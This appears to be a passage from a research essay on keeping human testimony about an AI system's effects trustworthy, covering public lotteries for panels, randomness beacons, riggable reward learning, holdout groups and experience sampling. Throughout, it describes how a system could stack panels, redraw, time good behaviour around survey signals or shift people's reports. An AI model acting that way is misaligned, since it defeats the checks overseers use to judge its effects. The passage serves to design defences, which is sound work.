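If a computer makes the draw, the public has to trust the organisers' account of it, which is not always reliable. Flanigan and colleagues recall that in 2017 and 2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through his personal connections. Activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then asked whether it had been biased.

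Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, recommend choosing the final panel by an ordinary lottery. The organisers publish 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, with codes in place of names. A volunteer who is on 47 of them knows her chance of selection is 4.7%. A lottery machine then draws three digits in public, and the panel with that number is selected. Organisers in Michigan did this in 2020.

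Limiting the fairest possible draw to a list of 1,000 panels makes it only slightly less fair. In 11 real pools, the lowest chance of selection fell by at most 0.21 percentage points. A list ten times as long would match the fairest draw more closely and require only one more ball. Maximum-entropy sortition fits this format less well, because it has far too many panels to list and organisers have to publish a random selection of them. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee with 99% confidence only that nobody's chance is off by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is loose for someone whose chance was below 1% to begin with.

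A public lottery shows that the stated chances are real but not that the list of panels is honest, as Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge. If a volunteer appears on nearly every panel, onlookers cannot tell whether the quotas require it or somebody arranged it. The 42 panels that hid the miserable volunteers would also pass inspection, because everyone's count is correct. A better safeguard is to publish the software and have it derive all its random choices from a public random number. Auditors with access to the pool data can then rerun it and should get the same list.

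Publishing the list before the draw also has a drawback when the adversary can read it. It narrows the possible panels from trillions to 1,000, so the consuming system can see who is likely to testify. The organisers could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the draw and the list itself afterwards. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and with a secret random key mixed in, it reveals nothing about the contents. Volunteers would then have to wait until after the draw to check their chances. That seems acceptable here, though it would spoil some of the spectacle for an ordinary assembly.

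### Public random numbers

A panel can be drawn with lottery balls, but only the people in the room can watch the draw directly. Everyone else has to rely on video, which a superintelligence could fake. The alternative is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers for anyone to use. IEEE Spectrum lists jury duty and tax audits as uses, but adds that such draws are fairer only if people are confident that the numbers are truly random. Existing beacons give people different reasons for that confidence.

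The conventional kind follows a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One example, CURBy-RNG at the University of Colorado Boulder, issues 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It belongs to a network in which each record includes the fingerprint of earlier ones, so altering an old number would break the chain. An intact chain shows that a number has not changed since its publication, but the operator could still have known the number beforehand.

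A second service, drand (the Distributed Randomness Beacon Daemon), has a group of operators generate random numbers together. Users can verify that a number came from the group, but they have to trust that not too many of its members colluded.

In 2025 NIST and the University of Colorado launched a beacon with a stronger claim, and NIST calls it a traceable and certifiable service. The claim rests on a Bell test, an experiment on pairs of entangled photons. Two stations 110 metres apart each measure one photon of a pair at the same moment. If the equipment were replaying answers from a prepared list, the two sets of results could agree only up to a certain limit. Entangled photons exceed that limit, which is evidence that the results did not exist in advance and so nobody could have known them.

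The beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 runs over 40 days, according to the Nature Asia (2025) summary. Each successful run produces 512 bits. The published paper, *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025), certifies that these bits are uniform to within a small error. That error multiplied by the probability of success is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion.

The Bell test certifies how the raw numbers arose, but somebody could still tamper with them before they reach the public. The preprint *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a protocol, Twine, that guards against this. Three separate parties each keep a chain of records of their part of the process. The chains include fingerprints from one another, so no party can alter its past records unnoticed. One of the three is drand, which supplies an independent seed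 for the program that turns raw measurements into uniform bits. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Peter Brown says an outsider would have to falsify the measurement records and the chains at several locations simultaneously to go undetected.

That should defeat most human attackers, but it may not defeat a superintelligence with access to every party's computers. A cautious organiser could add a three-digit number from the beacon to one from lottery balls drawn before witnesses, and keep the last three digits of the sum. The result is fair if either source is fair, provided neither operator can see the other's number before settling their own.

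### The order of steps

Even a perfect random number is worthless if it arrives too early. A system that already knows the number will be 417 can give its favourite panel that number. *Criteria for the acceptability of an allotment procedure* (2019), a post on a blog about sortition, therefore requires organisers to make all their public statements first. Only then may they launch the random procedure, in public and exactly once, and the outcome must be public immediately. For a two-stage panel of witnesses, a safe order would be:

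1. Fix the sampling frame and publish its fingerprint.
2. Fix the quotas, the panel size and the selection software, and name the future beacon numbers that will decide each draw.
3. Draw the invitations with the first of those numbers.
4. Close the pool and publish its fingerprint.
5. Compile the numbered panels with the second number, and publish the list or its fingerprint.
6. Wait for the last number, which picks the panel.

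Organisers set the quotas before sending invitations because anyone who has seen the volunteers can tailor the quotas to them. Sometimes no panel can meet every quota, as happened with one of the ten pools in the Leximin tests. In that case the organisers had ranked the quotas by importance. If organisers publish such a ranking at step 2, nobody has to decide later whose representation to sacrifice.

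The last step must also happen only once. In the pool with ten miserable volunteers, a fair draw leaves them all out 33% of the time. A system that could draw three times and choose among the results would raise this to 70%, and ten draws would raise it to 98%. A failed run could become an excuse for a second draw, and the quantum beacon had 20 failed runs. The organisers should say in advance which number they will use if the beacon fails.

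Some panel members drop out after the draw. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, study how to choose replacements, and Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, look for panels that withstand dropouts. If the consuming system chose the replacements, it could discourage an unhappy member from staying and then choose who took the seat. The published list should therefore name each panel's alternates, in order, so that the random number that selects the panel also selects its alternates.

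The consuming system could safely carry out steps 3 and 5, because anyone with the data and the beacon numbers can repeat them and detect a false invitation list or a stacked set of panels. Repeating these steps would not reveal whether the frame left out a refugee camp, whether an invitation arrived, or why a volunteer withdrew. To check those things, organisers need people on the ground who do not depend on the system for their information.

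## Formal models of people the system has already influenced

The last of the eight openings remains even in a perfectly run draw, because the system can influence people before they are drawn. Suppose 40% of humanity would be content if the system had left everyone alone, and its influence raises the share to 70%. In a fair random sample of 10,000 people, about 70% will then be content, give or take a percentage point. This is an unbiased estimate for the influenced population. The influence does not make people in the sample differ from those outside it, so Meng's data defect correlation is as harmless as in any other fair draw. A census of all eight billion people would include the same extra 30 points.

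The system could have produced those 30 points, and the same 70%, by improving lives, for instance by curing back pain. It could also have produced them by changing only how people feel about their lives, or only what they tell a survey.

An unpredictable draw makes it harder for a system to tamper with particular panel members, but no harder to influence everyone. A system that already talks to billions of people might raise scores across the whole population by 30 points with one change to how it talks, and the effort required would hardly depend on the number of listeners.

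*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decisions to its reward. When a system chooses whose reports count, one path runs from its decisions through the choice of people to their reports. Random sampling removes that path, but it leaves another that runs from the system's decisions through people's lives and opinions to their reports. No one would want to remove this second path completely, since a system that is supposed to do people good has to affect their lives.

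The same analysis suggests a partial solution. If reports affect the reward only by informing the system's own decisions, its only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. Freedman and colleagues' simulated agent met this condition because its reward was the teachers' hidden utility. But developers of a real system cannot observe hidden welfare, so they have to score the system on something they can measure, most obviously people's reports.

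### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever one the parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child earns 10 points for ending up with the goal of being a banker and 1 point for ending up with the goal of being a doctor.

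If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has a 50% chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. If the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one only reveals an existing fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

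The exact definitions use reward functions, which are rules that score a whole course of events. After a history *h* of actions and observations, the learner gives each candidate reward function a probability. Let *C*(*h*) be the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The expected conclusion is then

Σ P(*h* | policy) × *C*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible histories and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A process is unriggable if this sum is the same for every policy, at every stage, and riggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the state of the world *w* alone fixes how probable each reward function *R* is, so that the agent only has to work out which world it is in:

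P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. With the independent parents, the mother might be about to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would then become certain that banking or medicine is the right career depending on which parent they asked, and no fact about that world could make both conclusions correct.

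The difference matters because an agent can exploit a process whose average it cannot shift. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is meant to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The stacked list of 42 panels in the previous section was correct on average but has the same flaw.

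Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south and a parent on either side. Each step subtracted 0.1 points, and the mother's answer counted as the correct one. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent never asked. Without an answer, it treated "banker" and "doctor" as equally likely, so it took the money and calculated its score as 4.9 points. Judged by the mother's answer, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. When the mother was sure to say "banker", the agent still went to ask, although it could already predict the answer, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but scored 2.45 by the mother's answer, while an agent that asked the mother scored 5.0.

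The agent that never asks is the most worrying of these for human testimony. A system that expects bad results has a reason to delay the survey, so someone else should set the schedule, and a missing survey shouldn't count as a neutral result.

A coin toss prevents the child from choosing which parent answers. If the mother favours banking and the father medicine, the expected conclusion is an even split between the two careers, whatever the child does. The child can discover the result of the toss and the parents' opinions but cannot influence them. Selecting a panel of witnesses with a public random number likewise prevents the system from choosing who is on it.

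But suppose the child can spend the month before the toss telling the father horror stories about hospitals, after which he too will say "banker". The child is now certain to become a banker if it tells the stories and has only a 50% chance if it doesn't, so the process is riggable again. The child expects 10 points if it tells the stories and 5.5 if it doesn't, so it gains by telling them as long as doing so reduces its score by less than 4.5 points, even though the coin is fair.

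### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that would also work against the campaign, and they illustrate it with an envelope. If an agent is told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put a message in the envelope, but that message would be no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

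In general, the designers choose a default policy, such as doing nothing. For each possible world, they work out what the learning process would have concluded under that policy and treat the result as the right goal for that world. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. On the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the agent pursued whatever she would have said and gained nothing by avoiding her.

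For human testimony, the system would be instructed to go by what a random panel would have said if the system had never existed. The system would then gain nothing by persuading people. But nobody can observe what that panel would have said, so somebody has to estimate it. If the system makes the estimate, its evidence about human lives is once again its own inference, which the reports were supposed to check.

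Armstrong and colleagues add two limits. A learning process that humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which is an unsolved problem. The first limit is a serious drawback in a safeguard meant to keep humans in charge, because they have to give up later corrections.

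The remedy is also better suited to deciding what counts as a good life than to finding out how someone's life is going. If the system cures a woman's back pain, the version of her that it never influenced would still report pain, so a system relying only on that report would have no evidence that the cure worked. Information about how a person's life is going has to come from the person living it.

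The paper's appendix gives an algebraic alternative, which adjusts the conclusion after each action by the amount that action was expected to shift it. In the survey, this would mean subtracting the expected shift of 30 points from the reported 70%. That requires a trustworthy estimate of the influence, preferably from a source other than the system.

### Measuring influence with a holdout group

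The standard way to get such a figure is to keep a randomly chosen group of people, called the holdout group, away from the influence and compare them with people who were exposed. Random selection makes the holdout group resemble everyone else on average.

Suppose organisers question 500 exposed and 500 unexposed people, of whom 70% and 40% are content. The difference is 30 points, and its standard error is

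√(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.4 × 0.6/500) = 0.03,

or 3 points. The usual 95% range is about twice that on either side, which gives an estimate of 30 ± 6 points.

The calculation assumes that the influence stays with the people who were exposed. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) uses the term interference for cases in which a person's outcome also depends on what happens to others. Unexposed people still talk to exposed friends, read what they write and vote in the same elections. If half the influence reaches them this way, 55% of them will be content and the measured difference will be only 15 points, again with a margin of 6. An auditor would confidently report that the influence lies between 9 and 21 points, and would put contentment without the system at 55% instead of 40%. If all the influence reached them, the two groups would match and the system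 would appear to have no influence.

Leakage usually makes influence look smaller than it is, but can also make it look larger. If the holdout group resents missing out and its contentment drops to 35%, the difference between the groups grows to 35 points.

One remedy is to assign whole clusters of people who have few links to anyone outside, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes for social networks. For a worldwide system, that might mean holding out remote villages or islands. The estimate is then less precise, because people in the same village tend to resemble one another. Suppose each group of 500 consists of ten villages with 50 respondents each, and answers within a village have a correlation of 0.05. The margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 1.9, and the estimate becomes 30 ± 11. The effect in isolated villages may also differ from the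 effect in Lagos or London.

Influence can also spread through what the system learns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted celebrity videos urging people to go to bed. Late-night use among people in the campaign rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after it ended. They think the recommendation algorithm learned from viewers' reactions how much they liked celebrity content. A system that learns from exposed people could apply what it learned to anyone else it deals with. If people and software both retain the effects, switching the system off for a month would not produce people free of its influence either.

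The consuming system should therefore not learn who is in the holdout group. This is hard to arrange because people who never use the system may be easy to identify.

### Early draws, baselines and staggered exposure

Drawing the panel before the system reaches anyone helps only if the members also testify early or stay unexposed. If they live among the system's users before testifying, the system will influence them like everyone else, and it will have longer to find out who they are.

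Testimony collected before the system arrives provides a baseline. If organisers record that 40% of people are content before it arrives and 70% afterwards, they attribute the 30-point difference to the system. This method has no unexposed group that the system could influence indirectly, but anything else that affects contentment in the meantime distorts the result. The table shows what each method would find if the true influence were 30 points and the baseline 40%. In two of the rows, a recession makes everyone's contentment 10 points lower than it would have been.

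| What else happens | Exposed people content | Unexposed people content | Estimate from baseline | Estimate from holdout group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Half the influence leaks | 70% | 55% | 30 points | 15 points |
| A recession | 60% | 30% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Both | 60% | 45% | 20 points | 15 points |

Using both methods is better than using either alone, because if their estimates disagree, the auditor knows that something is wrong. The auditor cannot tell from the disagreement which estimate to believe, and in the last row both are too low.

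Baselines also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in the environment as causes of changing values. A record of what people wanted before the system arrived becomes a less reliable guide each year to what they would want now without it. For AI systems already in wide use, it is too late to record a baseline free of their influence.

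A staggered release is easier to justify than a permanent holdout, because everyone eventually gets the system. Organisers divide people into, say, four groups and draw lots for the order in which the groups get access. Those still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose the system's full effect is 30 points, and its influence on people still waiting grows in proportion to the share who have access, reaching half the full effect when nearly everyone has it. The measured difference would be about 26 points with one group exposed, 23 with two and 19 with three. The decline is a sign that the system is influencing people who are still waiting, and extending the line back to the point where nobody has access gives the full 30 points.

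That extrapolation assumes the leak grows linearly, and the difference could also shrink because the effect wears off. The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so staggering access can measure a system's effects on people in its first months or years, but not over decades.

### Whose standards should count

Even an exact figure of 30 points would not show whether the influence was good for people, because curing pain and lowering expectations could produce the same number. To tell them apart, somebody has to decide whose judgement of the change counts, and the influence has also changed the people judging.

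*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with a separate reward function *R*θ for each cognitive state θ, instead of the usual single fixed function that scores everything an AI does. A cognitive state includes anything inside a person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change both the world and θ.

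In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea of being shown them and scores it at −100. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at +100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state.

Suppose the AI's score at each moment comes from Bob as he is at that moment, so its total is the sum of *R*θₜ over time, where θₜ is his state at time *t*. Three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, and each further one adds 100. Carroll and colleagues find that influencing Bob is the best policy for any period longer than two steps. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose to influence a person if the person would then give it a higher long-run average score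 than they could uninfluenced.

Random sampling of moments collects each report from the person as they are when the signal arrives. An AI that tried to maximise the average of these reports would therefore have a reason to make people easier to please, however fairly organisers chose the people and the moments.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial state θ₀ would protect him here, but it gives no weight to later changes in what people want. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy material, and draw him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot that treats a patient's initial views as final would keep encouraging his unhealthy ways of thinking. Scoring by the initial state can even favour influence that makes people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate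 being one. An AI that scores by his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and stay one.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either. It can remove the system's incentive to manipulate people slowly, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust.

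Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what it means for an AI to serve someone who changes, and found flaws in all of them.

| Notion | How it judges the AI's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's state at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person's state at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By the person's state at the start | Freezes people, and may make their later selves miserable |
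| Natural shifts reward | By the states the person would have gone through without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the state at each moment, but people must develop as they would have without the AI | Often leaves little the AI may do |
| Myopic reward | By the current state, one step ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the AI can do |
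| Privileged reward | By one state chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | By every state the person could be in, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these correspond to ways of collecting testimony. A panel questioned before exposure to the AI provides something like the initial reward, and a panel asked to look back at the end provides the final reward. A holdout group shows roughly how people would have developed without the AI, which the natural shifts reward requires. Choosing when to question people and whom to keep unexposed is therefore partly a moral choice about whose standards to use.

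### Influence that people may want

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same states, actions and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana, but no general rule based only on the states, actions and scores can give both answers. Reports from a perfectly random panel would not distinguish the cases either, if they recorded only how much people liked what the AI was doing.

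A holdout group doesn't fully solve the problem, because people isolated from the system cannot report what life with it is like. A Diana who has never exercised can describe her inactive life, but she can only guess what exercising would be like. Isolation also changes the lives of the people in the group. If everyone else uses the system to find jobs and doctors, people kept away from it are left behind, which may be much worse than living in a world where the system never existed. Organisers would also be withholding any real benefits from them.

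*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects to treating influence as contamination, arguing that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. Schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and health services try to change people's desire to smoke. Even asking a question can shape the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the probabilities are the same. On this view, people have no uninfluenced preferences for even a careful survey to find, and ParetoUD is so conservative that it would often recommend doing nothing.

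Kanwal and Tran would let an AI change people within limits. Under one limit, the AI may not push the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values above a set amount. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that people looking back at the end not much regret how things went. That would protect Derek from becoming a poet, but it would not protect Bob, because once he believes the conspiracy theories he will look back on his conversion with approval. The final reward has the same flaw. Kanwal and Tran also want people's changing values to stay "epistemically grounded" and safe from manipulation. Protecting Bob would depend on those conditions, and someone still has to define manipulation.

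That judgement is closer to policy advice than to testimony. Bob can report how he feels, but whether an AI should be allowed to change people as it changed him concerns rules for everyone. A citizens' assembly could consider the question, given time to learn how the influence works and what it does to people. The assembly should ideally meet before the system reaches its members, because people who had already been through Bob's conversion would probably approve of it.

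## Field studies that sample moments of experience

The safeguard also selects moments by lottery, using the experience-sampling method, which psychologists have used for about half a century. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson, who developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, gave people a pager and a stack of paper questionnaires. When the pager beeped, the person wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. Researchers now use phones both to signal people and to collect their answers.

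Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, used an iPhone application that worked like this:

1. Each participant says when they usually wake up and go to sleep, and how many signals a day they will accept (three, unless they change it).
2. A program divides their waking day into as many blocks as there are signals.
3. It picks a random time in each block, separately for every participant, and picks new times each day.
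4. At each of those times the phone asks a few questions about the present moment. The first is "How are you feeling right now?", which the participant answers on a sliding scale from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good).
5. The signals continue until the participant gives up or has answered 50 times.

Most experience-sampling studies are much smaller than Killingsworth and Gilbert's, which analysed 2,250 adults. Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis*, reviewed 162 recent studies in psychology and psychiatry. The median study analysed 123 people and lasted ten days, with five signals a day. Only 3.7% of the studies used a representative sample, while 67.9% used a convenience sample. Killingsworth and Gilbert's participants had also selected themselves. They signed up on a website, many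 of them presumably after reading about it in the press, and 73.9% lived in the United States. Field studies of this kind usually select moments at random, but not people.

### What random timing adds

Random timing prevents both respondents and the system that uses their reports from choosing which moments are sampled. People who can answer whenever they like may wait for a quiet minute, which leaves out the hours when a baby is screaming. A system has more to gain from choosing. For example, a system that runs a nursing home and knows that the survey takes place on Fridays at three could provide music and cake for that hour and neglect the residents for the other 111 waking hours of the week.

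If the signal can come at any waking minute, the same party affects only one report in 112. To raise the share of contented reports by ten percentage points, the system has to make residents content for an extra 10% of their waking time, which is what the survey is meant to reward. The system could still change how residents feel about neglect, or how they describe it.

Dividing the day into blocks weakens this protection. With five signals in a 15-hour day, each block lasts three hours. After a signal, no other can come until the block ends, so on average half of each block carries no risk of a question. If two hours pass without a signal, one is certain to come in the third. A system that can see the signals could save its efforts for the times when one is due. Peeters and colleagues found this semirandom timing in 46.9% of studies, fixed times in 29.6% and fully random times in 14.8%.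 Blocks are a sensible choice for ordinary research, because they spread the signals over the day and nobody is trying to manipulate the reports.

Fully random timing is safer when a system has a stake in the answers. A beacon that issues new random numbers every minute, like the one in Boulder, could be used to select which panel members to ask at that moment. Nobody could know about a signal in advance, and having just answered one would not change a person's chance of getting another. The signals would be less evenly spaced, though. Someone who gets five a day on average would get none on about one day in 150. This hardly matters when thousands of people are reporting.

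The system may still detect a signal as it arrives, since the phone that delivers the signal may also run the system. In the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed, participants typically had 30 minutes to respond, and the limits ranged from 90 seconds to eight hours. Half an hour is long enough for a chatbot to improve someone's mood before they answer. Organisers can reduce the problem by using a separate device, asking about the moment just before the signal, and setting a short time limit, though a shorter limit means participants miss more signals.

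An application that signals people only in their usual waking hours also misses a woman who lies awake at three in the morning worrying about her rent. Many of the studies in the review timed their signals to participants' waking hours or work schedules. Waking people to ask how they feel would be cruel and would distort their answers, so asking them the next morning about the night is probably the best substitute, though it relies on memory.

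### Momentary and remembered reports

Asking people once a year how their year had been would produce different answers from sampling their moments, though it would be far cheaper. Kahneman and Riis explain why in *Living, and thinking about it*. By a common estimate, a person lives through about 20,000 distinct moments in a waking day and forgets nearly all of them. Kahneman and Riis distinguish the experiencing self, which lives these moments, from the remembering self, which answers questions about last year using a small and unrepresentative selection of them.

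Experiments suggest how memory makes that selection. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes a study in which people continuously rated their feelings while watching short films, some pleasant and some horrible. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of the most intense rating and the last one predicted people's overall judgments well (the peak/end rule), and length had no independent effect (duration neglect).

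In another experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, people tended to choose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some more.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 hospital patients having a colonoscopy. Each patient rated their pain from 0 to 10 every 60 seconds, when prompted by a computer. Near the end, staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient at random to the usual procedure or to a longer one. In the longer one, the doctor let the tip of the colonoscope rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which hurt less than the earlier stages.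 Afterwards, patients rated the whole experience from memory.

| | Usual procedure | Longer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain during the procedure | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Remembered discomfort, from 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of several unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |

Average pain multiplied by duration was 99 in the first group and 97 in the second, so both groups experienced about the same total pain, but the second remembered about 10% less. Duration had a correlation of only 0.10 with remembered discomfort. Nearly nine in ten patients had received midazolam, a sedative that impairs memory, but duration was no more closely related to remembered discomfort among patients who had no anaesthetic.

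If a consuming system's success depended on remembered reports, it could deliberately do what these doctors did and add a mildly unpleasant ending to a painful experience to earn a better score. Random signals prevent this because they weight experiences by how long they last. An hour of pain is twice as likely to coincide with a signal as half an hour of pain, and a milder ending cannot change earlier reports.

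Remembered reports still contain a good deal of information about moment-to-moment experience. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with the average of the minute-by-minute ratings (0.56) than with the peak (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33). If organisers can collect only remembered reports, these are much better than nothing, as long as nobody is trying to exploit their weaknesses.

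*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), by Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, introduced a compromise called the day reconstruction method. Participants recall the previous day episode by episode and record what they were doing and how they felt, following a procedure designed to reduce recall errors. Reports from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This is better evidence that the method captures general patterns, such as which activities people enjoy, than that any one woman's account is accurate.

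Day reconstruction also covers brief episodes that a few signals would probably miss. Someone who is in pain for only ten minutes a day may well mention it when she goes through the whole day. But the delay means that a system that talks to people every evening could retell their day to them before they report it. Organisers could limit this by picking the day at random and telling people only afterwards which day to describe.

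### What a record of activities misses

Killingsworth and Gilbert's results suggest that a system that already records what everybody does would still need to interrupt them with questions. Besides answering the question about feelings, participants said which of 22 activities they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. Their minds were wandering in 46.9% of the reports, and in at least 30% of the reports for every activity except making love.

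People whose minds were wandering rated their happiness 8.8 points lower on the 100-point scale than people who were concentrating. Those having pleasant daydreams were about as happy as those concentrating, but ratings were 7.2 points lower during neutral daydreams and 23.9 points lower during unpleasant ones.

Differences in activities explained only 3.2% of the variation in average happiness between people, while mind wandering explained 17.7%. A perfect log of who was commuting, cooking or watching television would have missed the larger factor, which only the person could report. A superintelligence would have far richer records than a list of 22 activities, and it might infer distress from a voice or a face, but those would still be its own inferences.

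### More people or more signals

Suppose organisers can afford 1,000 reports. They could signal 1,000 people once each, or 100 people ten times. The better choice depends on how much people differ from one another and how much each person's feelings vary from moment to moment. If the variance of people's personal averages is 1 and the variance of moments within a life is 2, then the variance of the overall average is

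1/*k* + 2/(*k* × *m*),

where *k* is the number of people and *m* is the number of signals each one receives. More signals shrink only the second term.

| How organisers spend 1,000 reports | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 100 signals each | 0.102 | 0.32 |
| 100 people, 10 signals each | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 500 people, 2 signals each | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 people, 1 signal each | 0.003 | 0.055 |

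Spreading the reports over 1,000 people instead of 100 cuts the variance to a quarter. Even if organisers monitored the 100 people at every moment of their lives, the variance could not fall below 0.01, because the organisers would still have picked them at random. If a system offers extremely detailed data about a small panel, the data are therefore less informative than they seem.

The formula assumes that the signals are independent. Ten signals on one day, all after the same piece of bad news, give organisers less information than ten spread over a month. A similar problem can arise when each person gets only one signal. If all 1,000 signals arrived during the same minute of a World Cup final, the reports would reflect the match more than people's usual experience. Organisers should draw a separate time for each person, as Killingsworth and Gilbert did.

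Recruitment costs can reverse the ranking. If *c* is the cost of recruiting one person divided by the cost of collecting one report, the most economical number of signals per person in this example is √(2*c*), or ten when recruiting someone costs as much as 50 reports. A budget equal to the cost of 6,000 reports would then pay for 100 people with ten signals each, giving a variance of 0.012, or about 117 people with one signal each, giving a variance of 0.026. This calculation leaves out the changes that repeated questioning can cause in the people who answer.

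Repeated signals also help distinguish people who usually feel bad from people who were signalled at a bad moment. Suppose the variation follows a bell curve, and organisers want to know how many people have a personal average at least two points below the mean for everyone. The true figure is 2.3%. With one signal each, 12% of people would give an answer that low, most of them because the signal came at an unusually bad moment. With ten signals each, 3.4% would have an average that low. Two signals each are enough to estimate how much of the variation is lasting, because lasting differences make a person's two answers resemble each other. Signalling 500 people twice therefore looks like a good compromise when recruitment is cheap, since it barely reduces the accuracy of the overall average.

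Repeated signals also show the order in which things tend to happen. Killingsworth and Gilbert found that people were about 1.2 points less happy if their minds had been wandering at the previous signal, but only 0.3 points less happy if their minds were wandering at the next one. They took this as strong evidence that mind wandering causes unhappiness rather than the other way round. The evidence is weaker than that, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could account for much of the gap. The order of events also cannot rule out a third factor, such as a worry that first distracts people and then upsets them.

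### Whether people know what they are experiencing

All of this assumes that people can tell what they are feeling when their phone prompts them. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks they can, with help. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a beeper sounds at random times and the person notes what they were experiencing just before the beep. Within a day, an interviewer discusses a few of these moments with them at length. The interviewer asks open questions instead of using a rating scale, and tries to keep the person describing each moment rather than theorizing about what they are generally like.

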